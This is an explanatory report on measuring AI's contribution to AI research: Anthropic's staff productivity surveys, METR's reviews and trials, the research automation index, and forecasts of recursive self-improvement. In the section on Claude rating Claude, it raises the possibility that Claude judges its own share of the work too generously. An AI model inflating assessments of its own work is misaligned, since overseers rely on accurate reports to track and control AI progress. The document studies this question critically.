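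The same study also compares Claude Sonnet 5's work with Anthropic's own production work. Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The model trained on this data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of the ten behaviours. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 examples, but it worked directly towards the audit score, while Anthropic's staff had to produce a model that behaves well in far more situations than the audit covers.

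Anthropic has also built CoBench, a test closer to its engineers' daily work. The model gets the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents as they stood on a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the cause they found. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, a threshold based on judgement rather than on staff scores. As with OpenAI's pull requests, the engineers' solution counts as the correct answer, so a model can match them but not beat them.

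OpenAI and Google don't appear to have published a contest in which their researchers and agents tackle an open research problem from the same starting point. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks, but that is an opinion. In September, OpenAI published agents' success rates on actual tasks its researchers had given them, grouped by how long each would probably take a person. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

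## Staff surveys of AI speedup

Anthropic has also asked its engineers and researchers how much more they get done with Claude. The typical answer was about 1.5 times as much in August 2025 and about four times as much in March 2026. These answers came from different groups responding to different questions, and Anthropic expects that the second is too high. But staff know things about their work that counting code doesn't show, such as whether a project needed the code at all.

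### August 2025: half as much again

The best-documented survey, which Anthropic (2025) reported in December, had 132 participants. Sixty-eight responded to posts on internal Slack channels. The other 64 were among 207 people Anthropic messaged directly, in 20 teams chosen to cover both research and products. The best models participants had were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

On average, participants said they used Claude in 59% of their work and got 50% more done because of it. They recalled figures of 28% and 20% for a year earlier. More than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work, so most were still closely checking what Claude produced.

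Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked respondents to choose a band for how Claude affected their productivity, such as 40–60% more done in the same time. The top band was anything over 100%, and 14% of respondents chose it. Anthropic doesn't appear to explain what number it used for that band when it calculated the average. If it counted each of those answers as a 110% gain but the respondents meant 300%, the average should have been about 27 percentage points higher.

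Respondents also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. They used Claude in 59% of their work, so this extra work made up about 16% of everything they did. It included dashboards, documentation and small repairs that nobody had found time for. If these shares apply to output, someone who produces 1.5 times as much as before produces only about 1.26 times as much excluding the extra work.

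The survey also shows why time saved is a poor guide to output. For most kinds of task, people reported spending slightly less time but producing considerably more. Some spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or work out what it did, or because they kept going on problems they would previously have given up on.

Anthropic lists several reasons for caution. Keen users may have been more likely to respond, the answers weren't anonymous, and employees may have wanted to be positive about their company's product. Few people can accurately recall how productive they were a year ago. As a rough check, Anthropic notes that merged pull requests per engineer rose by 67% when its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. This fits a 50% gain, but a pull request can be any size, and other things may have changed too.

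### How a few large answers raise the average

The next two surveys were much smaller. For the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, published in November 2025, Anthropic had 18 technical staff each spend over two hours testing the model on their own work. Most were among the company's 30 heaviest Claude Code users. Their median estimate was a productivity gain of 100%, or twice the output, and the mean was 220%, or 3.2 times the output.

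For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, published in February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 people and deliberately included staff from general research channels and maintenance roles. Their estimates of the increase in output ranged from 30% to 700%. The median was 100%, or twice the output, and the mean was 152%, or about 2.5 times the output.

In both surveys, a few very large answers pulled the mean well above the median. For example, if five engineers say that AI multiplies their output by 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 2 and 8, the median is 1.5 but the mean is 2.8, higher than four of the five answers.

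If the fifth engineer's 8 is accurate and all five engineers used to produce the same amount, the team now produces 2.8 times as much as before, and the mean is the right figure. If she guessed badly, the median is much safer, because it would be 1.5 whether she said 3 or 80.

High answers raised the mean substantially in both surveys. In the Opus 4.5 survey, nine of the 18 respondents reported gains of at least 100%. The overall mean was 220%, so those nine must have averaged more than 340%. In the Opus 4.6 survey, the mean was 152% and the highest answer was 700%. If only one person gave that answer, leaving it out would lower the mean to about 115%.

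The mean also fell between the two surveys, although the newer model was somewhat better. Anthropic says the February results were more modest than those from earlier surveys of its heaviest users. In surveys this small, the choice of respondents can easily affect the results more than a new model does.

Part of the gain also comes from the software around the model. Most participants in the Opus 4.5 survey said they would rather lose that model than lose Claude Code.

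### March 2026: four times the output

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported that technical staff had estimated their productivity gain from the model compared with having no AI at all. The geometric mean of their estimates was about four times. A geometric mean multiplies all the answers together and takes a root, which gives extreme answers less weight than an ordinary mean does. For the five engineers above, the geometric mean is about 2.1.

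*When AI builds itself* gives more detail about what seems to be the same survey. In March, Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that, on the kinds of projects they would have done anyway, they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. The geometric mean was also about four, so a few very large answers can't explain the result.

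| Survey | Model | Respondents | Median output multiple | Mean output multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 132 engineers and researchers | Not stated | About 1.5 |
| Opus 4.5 card, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly very heavy users | 2 | 3.2 |
| Opus 4.6 card, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16, from a wider range of roles | 2 | 2.5 |
| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 130 from research teams | About 4 | About 4 (geometric) |

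The median doubled between the last two surveys. Some of the rise is probably real, since Mythos Preview was a much stronger model than Opus 4.6. But the later survey had eight times as many respondents, who came from research teams, and Anthropic's earlier card doesn't include the exact wording of the productivity question. We therefore can't tell how much of the rise is due to the model.

Anthropic expects the true gain in March was "somewhat lower" than a factor of four. It suspects that many respondents hadn't thought carefully about the question's subtleties, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. It still considers the overall claim plausible, and believes a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

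People who have used AI daily for years also find it hard to estimate how fast they would work without it. One Anthropic employee said in May 2026 that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months.

Anthropic's own follow-up gives another reason to doubt first impressions. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed in several specific cases that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic checked these claims and found that each contribution was real, but smaller than staff had thought or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic looked only at positive claims, so it would have missed contributions that staff had underrated.

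### Speed, output and value

Two people with the same gain from AI can give very different survey answers if one considers the time saved and the other the value of the work. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the working week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9 weeks, even if AI helped with nothing else.

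The figure of 3.9 measures speed, and other measures of the same 40-hour week give lower numbers. The website took four hours, which left 36 for the work this person would have done anyway, so output on that work fell to 0.9 times its old level. If the website was worth the same as eight hours of the usual work, the week's total value was 44 ÷ 40, or 1.1 times its old level.

METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys often think of the tasks they do now, which would produce answers like the 3.9. The March 2026 poll should have reduced this problem because its question was about projects people would have worked on regardless. But the question was about output rather than value, so a respondent could have counted five extra versions of an experiment as more output on the same project.

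METR ran its own survey from February to April 2026 to measure gains in value separately from gains in speed. The 349 participants were technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. The median reported speedup was 3x, while the medians on three questions about value ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

One of these questions was how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills but no AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. The third was what fraction of the value they would still have delivered without AI. Someone who answered two months to the first question should answer half to the third, but answers to these two questions differed noticeably, so even careful wording doesn't produce one clear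 number.

METR's participants thought their value gain was 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times in March 2027. The rise is slower than in Anthropic's surveys, though METR's participants mostly didn't have Anthropic's best models. The 2025 and 2026 figures are broadly in line with what people reported in earlier studies.

The sample has serious weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI or an unusual interest in it. METR's own staff and their contacts were much more likely to respond. Around 70% of participants were paid, an average of $200 each.

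METR also found signs that the largest answers were too high. Seven people gave answers of at least 10 on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two others because their descriptions didn't fit what agents could do, and it had too little information to judge another two. The last respondent did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than value.

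METR's staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group it examined. METR weakly favours the explanation that they were more careful because they knew about its earlier findings on overestimation. Other possible explanations are that they overcorrected or that AI helps less with their work.

If Anthropic's staff were estimating speed, and the ratio between speed and value were the same as in METR's survey, their median of 4 would mean a value gain of about 1.9 to 2.7. This conversion is crude and assumes that the speed estimates are accurate. But the range includes Kwa's central estimate of 2.5, which he derived by a different method, using Anthropic's counts of code.

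Surveys inside other AI companies would help, especially if they used the same questions. METR's list of earlier surveys of comparable engineers and researchers includes Anthropic's and METR's own, but none by OpenAI or Google. METR recommends that companies survey more people, define the question better, and also ask managers or people who study productivity. Managers see what a whole team delivers and may be less attached to a favourite tool.

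### What a real fourfold gain would mean

Greenblatt of Redwood Research took the fourfold figure literally, as if all of Anthropic's technical staff worked four times as fast at everything, to see what would follow. His formula for research then gives

4^0.55 ≈ 2.15 times the pace of research with fixed computing power,

and (2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 ≈ 1.75 times the pace of AI progress overall. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as dramatic acceleration, so 1.75 would already be close.

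If Greenblatt came to believe this, he would expect AI to fully automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four, and to match people at AI research in about 2.5 years instead of five. He thought such a large gain was very unlikely. His own low-confidence guess was about 1.55, which would make overall progress only about 1.18 times as fast. He also thought well-informed Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail would put the gain closer to 1.5 than to 4.

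Anthropic didn't see AI speeding up its progress much either. Before Mythos Preview, its models' combined benchmark scores had started to rise 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast, depending on where Anthropic split the trend. But the company interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, with little help from AI.

That isn't strong evidence against a fourfold gain in March, because earlier and weaker models helped build Mythos Preview, and any help from Mythos Preview would appear only in later models. Greenblatt's argument is better as a test of what people at Anthropic believed. Anyone who took the figure literally should have expected AI progress to become much faster soon.

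Anthropic gave another reason for not drawing that conclusion. It estimated that overall progress would double only if the productivity gain were about 40-fold, roughly ten times what its staff reported. Under Greenblatt's formula, a gain of about 5.3-fold would be enough. The formula would require a 40-fold gain only if the exponent on labour were about 0.25 instead of 0.55, which is below even the 0.3 that he considers somewhat plausible. With an exponent of 0.25, a true fourfold gain would make progress only about 1.27 times as fast.

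Alternatively, Anthropic may never have regarded the 4 as a precise measure of how much faster its staff worked. Greenblatt suggested that the survey might mostly capture people's general impressions. In that case, Anthropic could reasonably expect staff to answer "40" by the time progress had really doubled, but their answers would be weak evidence of the actual gain.

Greenblatt complained that the system card gave almost no details of the survey, for a model that outsiders couldn't try. He wanted Anthropic to publish the question, how long people spent on it, and what its leaders believed. Anthropic later gave the number of respondents and the gist of the question, and said it expected the true figure to be lower, which answers part of his complaint. He also wanted a third party to survey employees. He was more interested in people who had thought hard about the different meanings of productivity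 than in a representative sample.

### Could Claude replace an entry-level researcher?

Anthropic surveyed its staff to estimate productivity, and also to assess whether Claude could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Its safety policy at the time required stronger safeguards for a model that could. The company asked its staff because Claude had reached the top marks on most of the automatic tests Anthropic had used to rule out this ability.

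In the Opus 4.5 survey, Anthropic decided in advance to rule the ability out if fewer than half the participants believed the model could completely automate a junior researcher and the median productivity multiple was below 3. None of the 18 participants thought the model had reached the threshold, although two called it a nearly complete replacement, with significant reservations. The median multiple was 2, so both conditions were met. The mean was 3.2, so the second condition would have failed if Anthropic had used the mean instead.

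Anthropic asked whether Opus 4.6, with better tools and supporting software, had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement within three months. Eleven of the 16 respondents said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more alarming answers. Some of their other answers had seemed inconsistent, such as very low estimates of how much the model helped them. Anthropic reported that each of the five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its summary gave the result as 0 of 16, and the company based its decision about the safety threshold primarily on the survey.

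Asking about inconsistent answers was sensible, but Anthropic should have questioned the other eleven respondents too. If some people had misread the threshold as easier than it was, others had probably misread it as harder, and correcting only one kind of mistake can move the result in only one direction.

Of the 18 respondents to the survey for Mythos Preview, one thought that Anthropic already had a drop-in replacement, and four thought there was a 50% chance it would have one after three months of work on the supporting software. This time Anthropic did not follow up with respondents, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers. Five of 18 is almost the same share as the five of 16 who initially gave such answers about Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview was far better. Perhaps people had begun to expect more from a replacement as the models improved.

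Respondents said that Mythos Preview was weaker than an entry-level researcher at managing its own work on vague, week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking its results. Anthropic gave the survey less weight than before. It decided that the model was below the threshold mainly because of its experience of using the model for everyday work.

Anthropic published a longer survey about Mythos Preview with its next model, Claude Opus 4.7. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi read the results as showing that most staff still didn't expect a full replacement within three months. They thought the model would probably manage week-long tasks with a clear scope and had a nearly even chance on vaguer ones.

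### METR's review of the survey evidence

Anthropic also relied on the Opus 4.6 survey in its February 2026 risk report, where it argued that the risk of catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found that the survey provided little evidence for it.

Their main objection was that the lowest probability anyone could choose for a replacement within three months was "<50%". Fifteen people who all thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as fifteen who thought it was 1%. A 40% chance would be a serious risk, so the survey couldn't show that the risk was very low.

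METR also doubted that staff could make this judgement well. Its own trials had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work, and this question was even harder because respondents had to predict how good a model could become with better tools. Some of them had spent little time using the model.

The wording may also have biased the answers. Anthropic told respondents at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model required the stricter safeguards. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording, the small sample and the selective follow-up minor problems. Based on the summaries it received, METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five people it contacted.

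Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, was more worried that a survey of a company's own employees could reflect groupthink, since they have professional and social reasons to agree with one another.

The review also found that one of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question about replacement. METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one didn't answer.

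METR expected Anthropic to correct this in the risk report and to add that the question had asked about "modest" improvements to the supporting software. It therefore wrote a second version of its review that dropped those two objections but kept the larger ones. Anthropic could have vetoed publication under the terms of the review, but it allowed both versions to appear without redactions.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about risk because of other evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important field of research in the months since its release. METR said it would probably have disagreed without that evidence.

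METR recommended that future surveys have more respondents, use neutral wording and either let respondents enter any percentage or include an option such as "<1%". It also thought that asking about full replacement missed a large part of the risk. If AI did all the coding, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the research direction, respondents could truthfully say that no researcher was replaceable, even as AI progress became far faster.

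## Ratings of how much research the AI leads

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI does, even where the AI replaces nobody. According to an automation index it published on 17 September 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The index is meant to show how far Anthropic is from what it calls recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy.

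### The six levels

Anthropic took its scale from Epoch AI, which proposed it in June along with its list of research tasks. The table applies the scale to a team testing whether a model learns arithmetic better if it sees easy problems first.

| Level | Epoch AI's definition, shortened | How the team runs its test |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Not used | AI adds nothing | A researcher writes the code, runs the test and interprets the results |
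| 1: Marginal | Occasionally convenient, but doesn't change how the work is done | She also asks AI to look up a command and polish her write-up |
| 2: Assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI drafts the code that sorts problems by difficulty, and she checks it and does the rest |
| 3: Collaborates | Does large chunks under close human direction | AI writes the training code and later the charts, while she picks the settings, decides which runs to repeat and joins the pieces |
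| 4: Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | She asks whether easy-first training helps. AI builds the datasets, runs the comparison and drafts a conclusion. She asks for one more run, then approves it |
| 5: Autonomous | Works end to end with little or no human involvement | AI runs the test as part of a larger project and acts on the result without anyone checking it |

Under Epoch AI's definition, AI leads a task at level 4 even though a person still makes the request, corrects the work and approves the result. An agent that repairs a broken test after a one-line request is therefore leading that task. Wheatley describes the move from collaborating to leading differently, as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction to take research. Epoch AI's definition doesn't require such decisions, so Claude could lead a quarter of the work at Anthropic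 without choosing any of the company's research directions.

Epoch AI's researchers rated their own tasks by judgement and called the ratings "quite subjective". They hoped somebody would improve the method enough to produce a trend that forecasters could extend. Anthropic published its attempt three months later.

### From work records to a percentage

Epoch AI compiled its list from earlier literature and brainstorming, whereas Anthropic started with records of real work. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and organised them into 542 nodes at different levels of detail. The finest level has 378 categories, averaging about 40 sampled tasks each.

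Claude then investigated how the company did these tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude assigned the automation levels.

Because the list is drawn from records, it includes dull work that a brainstorm might miss, but it leaves out work that nobody wrote down. If two researchers decide over lunch to drop a project, that decision may never enter the sample, even though it may matter more than a hundred logged bug fixes.

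IT之家's account gives no weights for the categories and mentions no person checking the ratings. According to Park (2026), in the Korean-language summary *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, outside experts looked for flaws in the proposed measurements at a workshop. This was a check on the design rather than on whether Claude rated a given task correctly.

In August, over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, with 26% at level 4 and none at level 5. At least 64% was therefore at level 3, so most of the work was still collaborative. If all 378 categories counted equally, Claude led about 98 of them in August and at most three in February.

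Anthropic's figures on computing power suggest that Claude leads a larger share of safety research than of other research. Park reports that in one week of July, safety research used 6% of the computing power for AI research and development but 12% of the power for the AI-led part, so its AI-led share was about twice that of other research. Anthropic did not count work that improves both safety and capabilities as safety research, so the true ratio could be different.

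### How the weights change the result

Suppose a team of ten completes 100 tasks in a week, with the staff working 400 hours and their agents 2,400. The six-to-one ratio comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which found it for interactive agents at the company in August. The other numbers are invented, and the importance scores are the team leader's guess at how much each kind of work matters to the next model.

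| Kind of task | Level | Tasks | Staff hours | Agent hours | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs and restarting failed runs | 4 | 26 | 20 | 1,200 | 10 |
| Building and running experiments | 3 | 66 | 260 | 1,150 | 40 |
| Choosing what to test and train next | 2 | 8 | 120 | 50 | 50 |
| Share that AI leads | | 26% | 5% | 50% | 10% |
| Share at level 3 or above | | 92% | 70% | 98% | 50% |

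In one week, AI led 26% of this team's tasks. Its share was 5% when tasks were weighted by staff hours, 10% by importance and 50% by agent hours.

Weighting tasks by staff hours undercounts agents' work, because people spend little time on a task once an agent leads it, and the undercount grows as agents improve. Weighting by agent hours can overcount it, since an agent can spend many hours on something that hardly matters. Another option is to weight each task by how long a person would need without AI. This would be more stable, but somebody would have to estimate those times, including for tasks that nobody would do by hand.

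Weighting tasks by importance comes closest to measuring what outsiders want to know, but importance is the hardest weight to measure. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck for agents' output at Anthropic. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. If attention limits the company's pace, the few tasks that still need a lot of it should get large weights, and AI probably leads those tasks least.

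Simply counting categories doesn't avoid the problem, because the result depends on how finely the list divides the work. Epoch AI divided tasks that need research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, more finely because people disagree about them. If Anthropic had split in two 20 of the 98 categories that Claude led, Claude's share would have risen from 26% to about 30%.

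The index doesn't measure speed, whichever of these weights are used. If AI took over tasks that used to fill 26% of researchers' time, and nothing else got faster, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times. If those tasks had filled only 10% of their time, the limit would be about 1.11 times. The actual effect also depends on how much AI speeds up the larger body of work at level 3.

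### Claude rating Claude

The share of work the AI leads depends heavily on how strict the judge is, because so much of the work is rated one level below "leads". Moving a tenth of the level 3 work up to level 4 would raise the share from 26% to about 32%, and moving a quarter of the level 4 work down to level 3 would lower it to just under 20%.

The definitions allow such differences. Suppose a researcher requests a comparison with a one-sentence prompt, the agent returns a finished comparison, and she sends it back three times with corrections. Her corrections could count as supervision (level 4) or as close direction (level 3). Cases like this are probably common, since OpenAI's researchers often had to step in even on long tasks that their agents completed.

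Claude might also be too generous to Claude, as it might be when judging next steps in research sessions. But even an impartial judge could give AI too much credit, because an agent leaves a full log of its work while a person's contribution may be one remark in a meeting. Anthropic's staff also gave Mythos Preview too much credit at first. Using a separate copy of Claude as the judge helps if the first was careless, but not if the records lack the information or both copies misread them in the same way.

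Park says outside verification would require a common method and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model. Anthropic could also have people rate a few hundred of the tasks without seeing Claude's answers, then publish how often they agreed with Claude. Agreement on the boundary between levels 3 and 4 would matter most.

### The comparison with February

Epoch AI didn't publish this scale until June, so Anthropic must have worked out the February figure afterwards. Any such reconstruction depends on how well people recorded their work at the time, and agents' logs may contain more information about a task than a researcher's old messages do.

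The task list is another problem because it dates from July. It may include jobs that didn't exist in February and omit jobs that people had stopped doing by July. Before the index came out, a reader of Redwood Research's blog had objected to this kind of measure, arguing that having AI changes what work a company does.

In an extreme case, a company has 100 tasks and AI leads none of them. Agents then make 35 new tasks, such as building dashboards, easy enough to be worth doing, and lead all of them. AI now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, although the staff still do everything they did before.

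Some of the work in Anthropic's index, though surely not all, must be work that wouldn't have been done without Claude. In Anthropic's 2025 staff survey, such work made up 27% of Claude-assisted work. If it made up the same proportion of the work Claude led in August 2026, and none of the company's other work, excluding it would lower the share Claude led from 26% to about 20%.

Automation can also make the share too low. Epoch AI notes that AI systems may not need to write memos summarising their findings, as human researchers do, if they can share information in other ways. The task would then disappear from the list, and its automation would not be counted. Epoch AI also warns that future AI might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

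The boundary between levels can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose all the tasks in February were spread evenly across the range from barely collaborating to almost leading. If agents then advanced by a quarter of a level on every task, the share of tasks they led would jump from zero to 25%.

The direction of the change is still believable, because Anthropic's staff got much stronger models during those months and merged far more code. But the rise from under 1% to 26% does not mean that AI's contribution to research grew 26-fold.

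### Forecasts, criticism and other companies

Some readers have used the index to forecast when AI will run the research. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extended the trend and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quoted this forecast with approval and thought it fitted other evidence that progress was speeding up. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.)

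The projected date for reaching 90% depends greatly on the curve. If the share was 1% in February and 26% in August, a straight line reaches 90% in about November 2027. An S-shaped curve, which is common when a new technology spreads, reaches it by about February 2027. Neither curve can be used to predict when work will reach level 5, because no work has reached that level yet. Anthropic also expects the figures to shift if companies coordinate on the pace of development, which its chief executive had called for a few days before the index came out.

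Critics have mostly objected to what people infer from the index. In October the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that an unnamed contact at Anthropic expected AI to surpass human researchers in nine months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) pointed out that the ratings can't support such a claim, because they describe AI's role in the work and don't compare its results to a human baseline. A company can let an agent lead a task that a good researcher would do better, if the agent's result is acceptable and much cheaper.

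The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz was more dismissive of self-improvement in general. He named four conditions for a cycle in which models build better successors: lower computing needs, faster training, stronger capabilities and gains that continue in later generations. "Zero of those four have been met," he said, as quoted in EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026). His conditions are much harder to meet than level 4, so they don't contradict the 26%, and Anthropic also reports no fully autonomous work.

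No other company appears to have published ratings on the scale by early December 2026. OpenAI's "automated research intern", to which people can delegate clearly specified tasks, sounds like level 4, but OpenAI hasn't said what share of its research the system leads. IT之家 reports that Anthropic calls its own measures prototypes and says comparisons between companies would need common methods and independent checks. If a competitor announced 40% using its own task list and its own model as judge, we couldn't tell which company had automated more.

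OpenAI and Anthropic have both published a different measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model compresses text before it learns to follow instructions and solve problems. Anthropic released its loss curve on 4 December, in response to OpenAI's, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Loss measures the model, so it can't show how much of the work to develop that model was done by AI.

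Anthropic plans to publish its automation figures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). It also plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor them, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The public may still not see the evidence, since Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative in its October assessment.

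## Controlled trials and outside head-to-head studies

Anthropic's ratings describe how much of the work Claude does, but not whether people would have done it faster or better. Randomised trials and head-to-head studies address that question. The trials measure how AI changes people's speed, while in the head-to-head studies agents and people attempt the same tasks under the same scoring. Most of these studies come from outside the companies, and the best-known used models that are now very old.

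### METR's trial with open-source developers

In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 real tasks in open-source projects they regularly worked on. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

Each developer first listed jobs their project needed, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that job. When AI was allowed, they chose their own tools, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested. METR paid them $150 an hour.

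The developers wrote the list before the coin toss, so splitting a job into more pieces or padding it with code couldn't improve the result for AI. Those changes can inflate counts of pull requests and lines of code.

A 19% increase in time is a task speedup of about 0.84, with a margin of error from 2% to 39% more time. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%, which would be a task speedup of 1.25. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine learning experts 38%. The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated reasonably well with the actual times, so their misjudgment was specific to the effect of AI.

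If Anthropic's staff overestimated their gain by the same ratio, their median answer of 4 in March 2026 would correspond to an actual gain of about 2.7. But people sometimes underestimate the gain. In an earlier trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, freelancers finished a small standard task 56% faster with AI but estimated the gain at only about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

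METR examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, so AI added little to what they already knew. The projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code, and had unwritten conventions. The models were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output. The fifth reason was developers' over-optimism about AI, which may have led them to use it on tasks where it didn't help.

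Inexperience with the tools does not seem to explain the slowdown. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed by a similar amount, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Longer practice might still have helped.

The study had only sixteen developers, and the size of the effect depends somewhat on the analysis. Without adjustment, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but those tasks happened to be slightly harder. Adjusting for this with the developers' own forecasts reduces the figure to 19%. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a great deal.

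### The follow-up, and people who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 codebases. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new ones took 4% less. The margin of error runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

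METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the trial lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably increased refusals. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks off their lists to avoid doing them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

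In a made-up example, a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 19.2 hours with AI, a task speedup of 2.9. If she leaves the two long tasks out of the trial, it measures a speedup of 1.05.

However, 2.9 would be a poor estimate of her output multiple if she would never have spent 20 hours on either job. Some of the missing tasks may be "Cadillac tasks" that people take on only because AI makes them easy. METR's developers did say they chose different kinds of work when they had agents. So the missing tasks make the trial understate task speedup more than it understates the gain in useful work.

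Other problems probably lower the estimate too. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without it. If developers gave up on the longest of these, the remaining tasks made working by hand look faster than it was. Developers also found it hard to report their hours when they worked on something else while an agent ran. Counting all the waiting time would make work with AI look slower. Differences in quality could shift the estimate either way, depending on whether developers used AI to write extra tests or to finish with worse code.

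METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of how much faster. Its progress report describes this method of measuring speedup as now unreliable.

METR is considering several replacement designs. More people might follow the rules if trials were shorter and paid more. A fixed set of tasks would stop developers from holding back the ones they want AI for, but the work would be less realistic. METR could also assign whole people instead of tasks, so that some use AI for everything and others never do. More people would refuse to take part under that design, because the second group would have to give up AI entirely.

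### Google's trial with its own engineers

Of the developers, only Google has published a randomised trial with its own staff. In the summer of 2024, it gave 96 engineers the same programming task and allowed half of them, chosen at random, to use AI. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) report in *How much does AI impact development speed?* that the task took an average of 96 minutes with AI and 114 without.

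The engineers started from ten files containing 474 lines of code and had to add a service that stored messages from a fictional product. They were done when all the tests passed. Engineers in the AI group had three tools, none of which was an agent in the current sense. One completed code as they typed, one adapted code they pasted, and one edited code on request.

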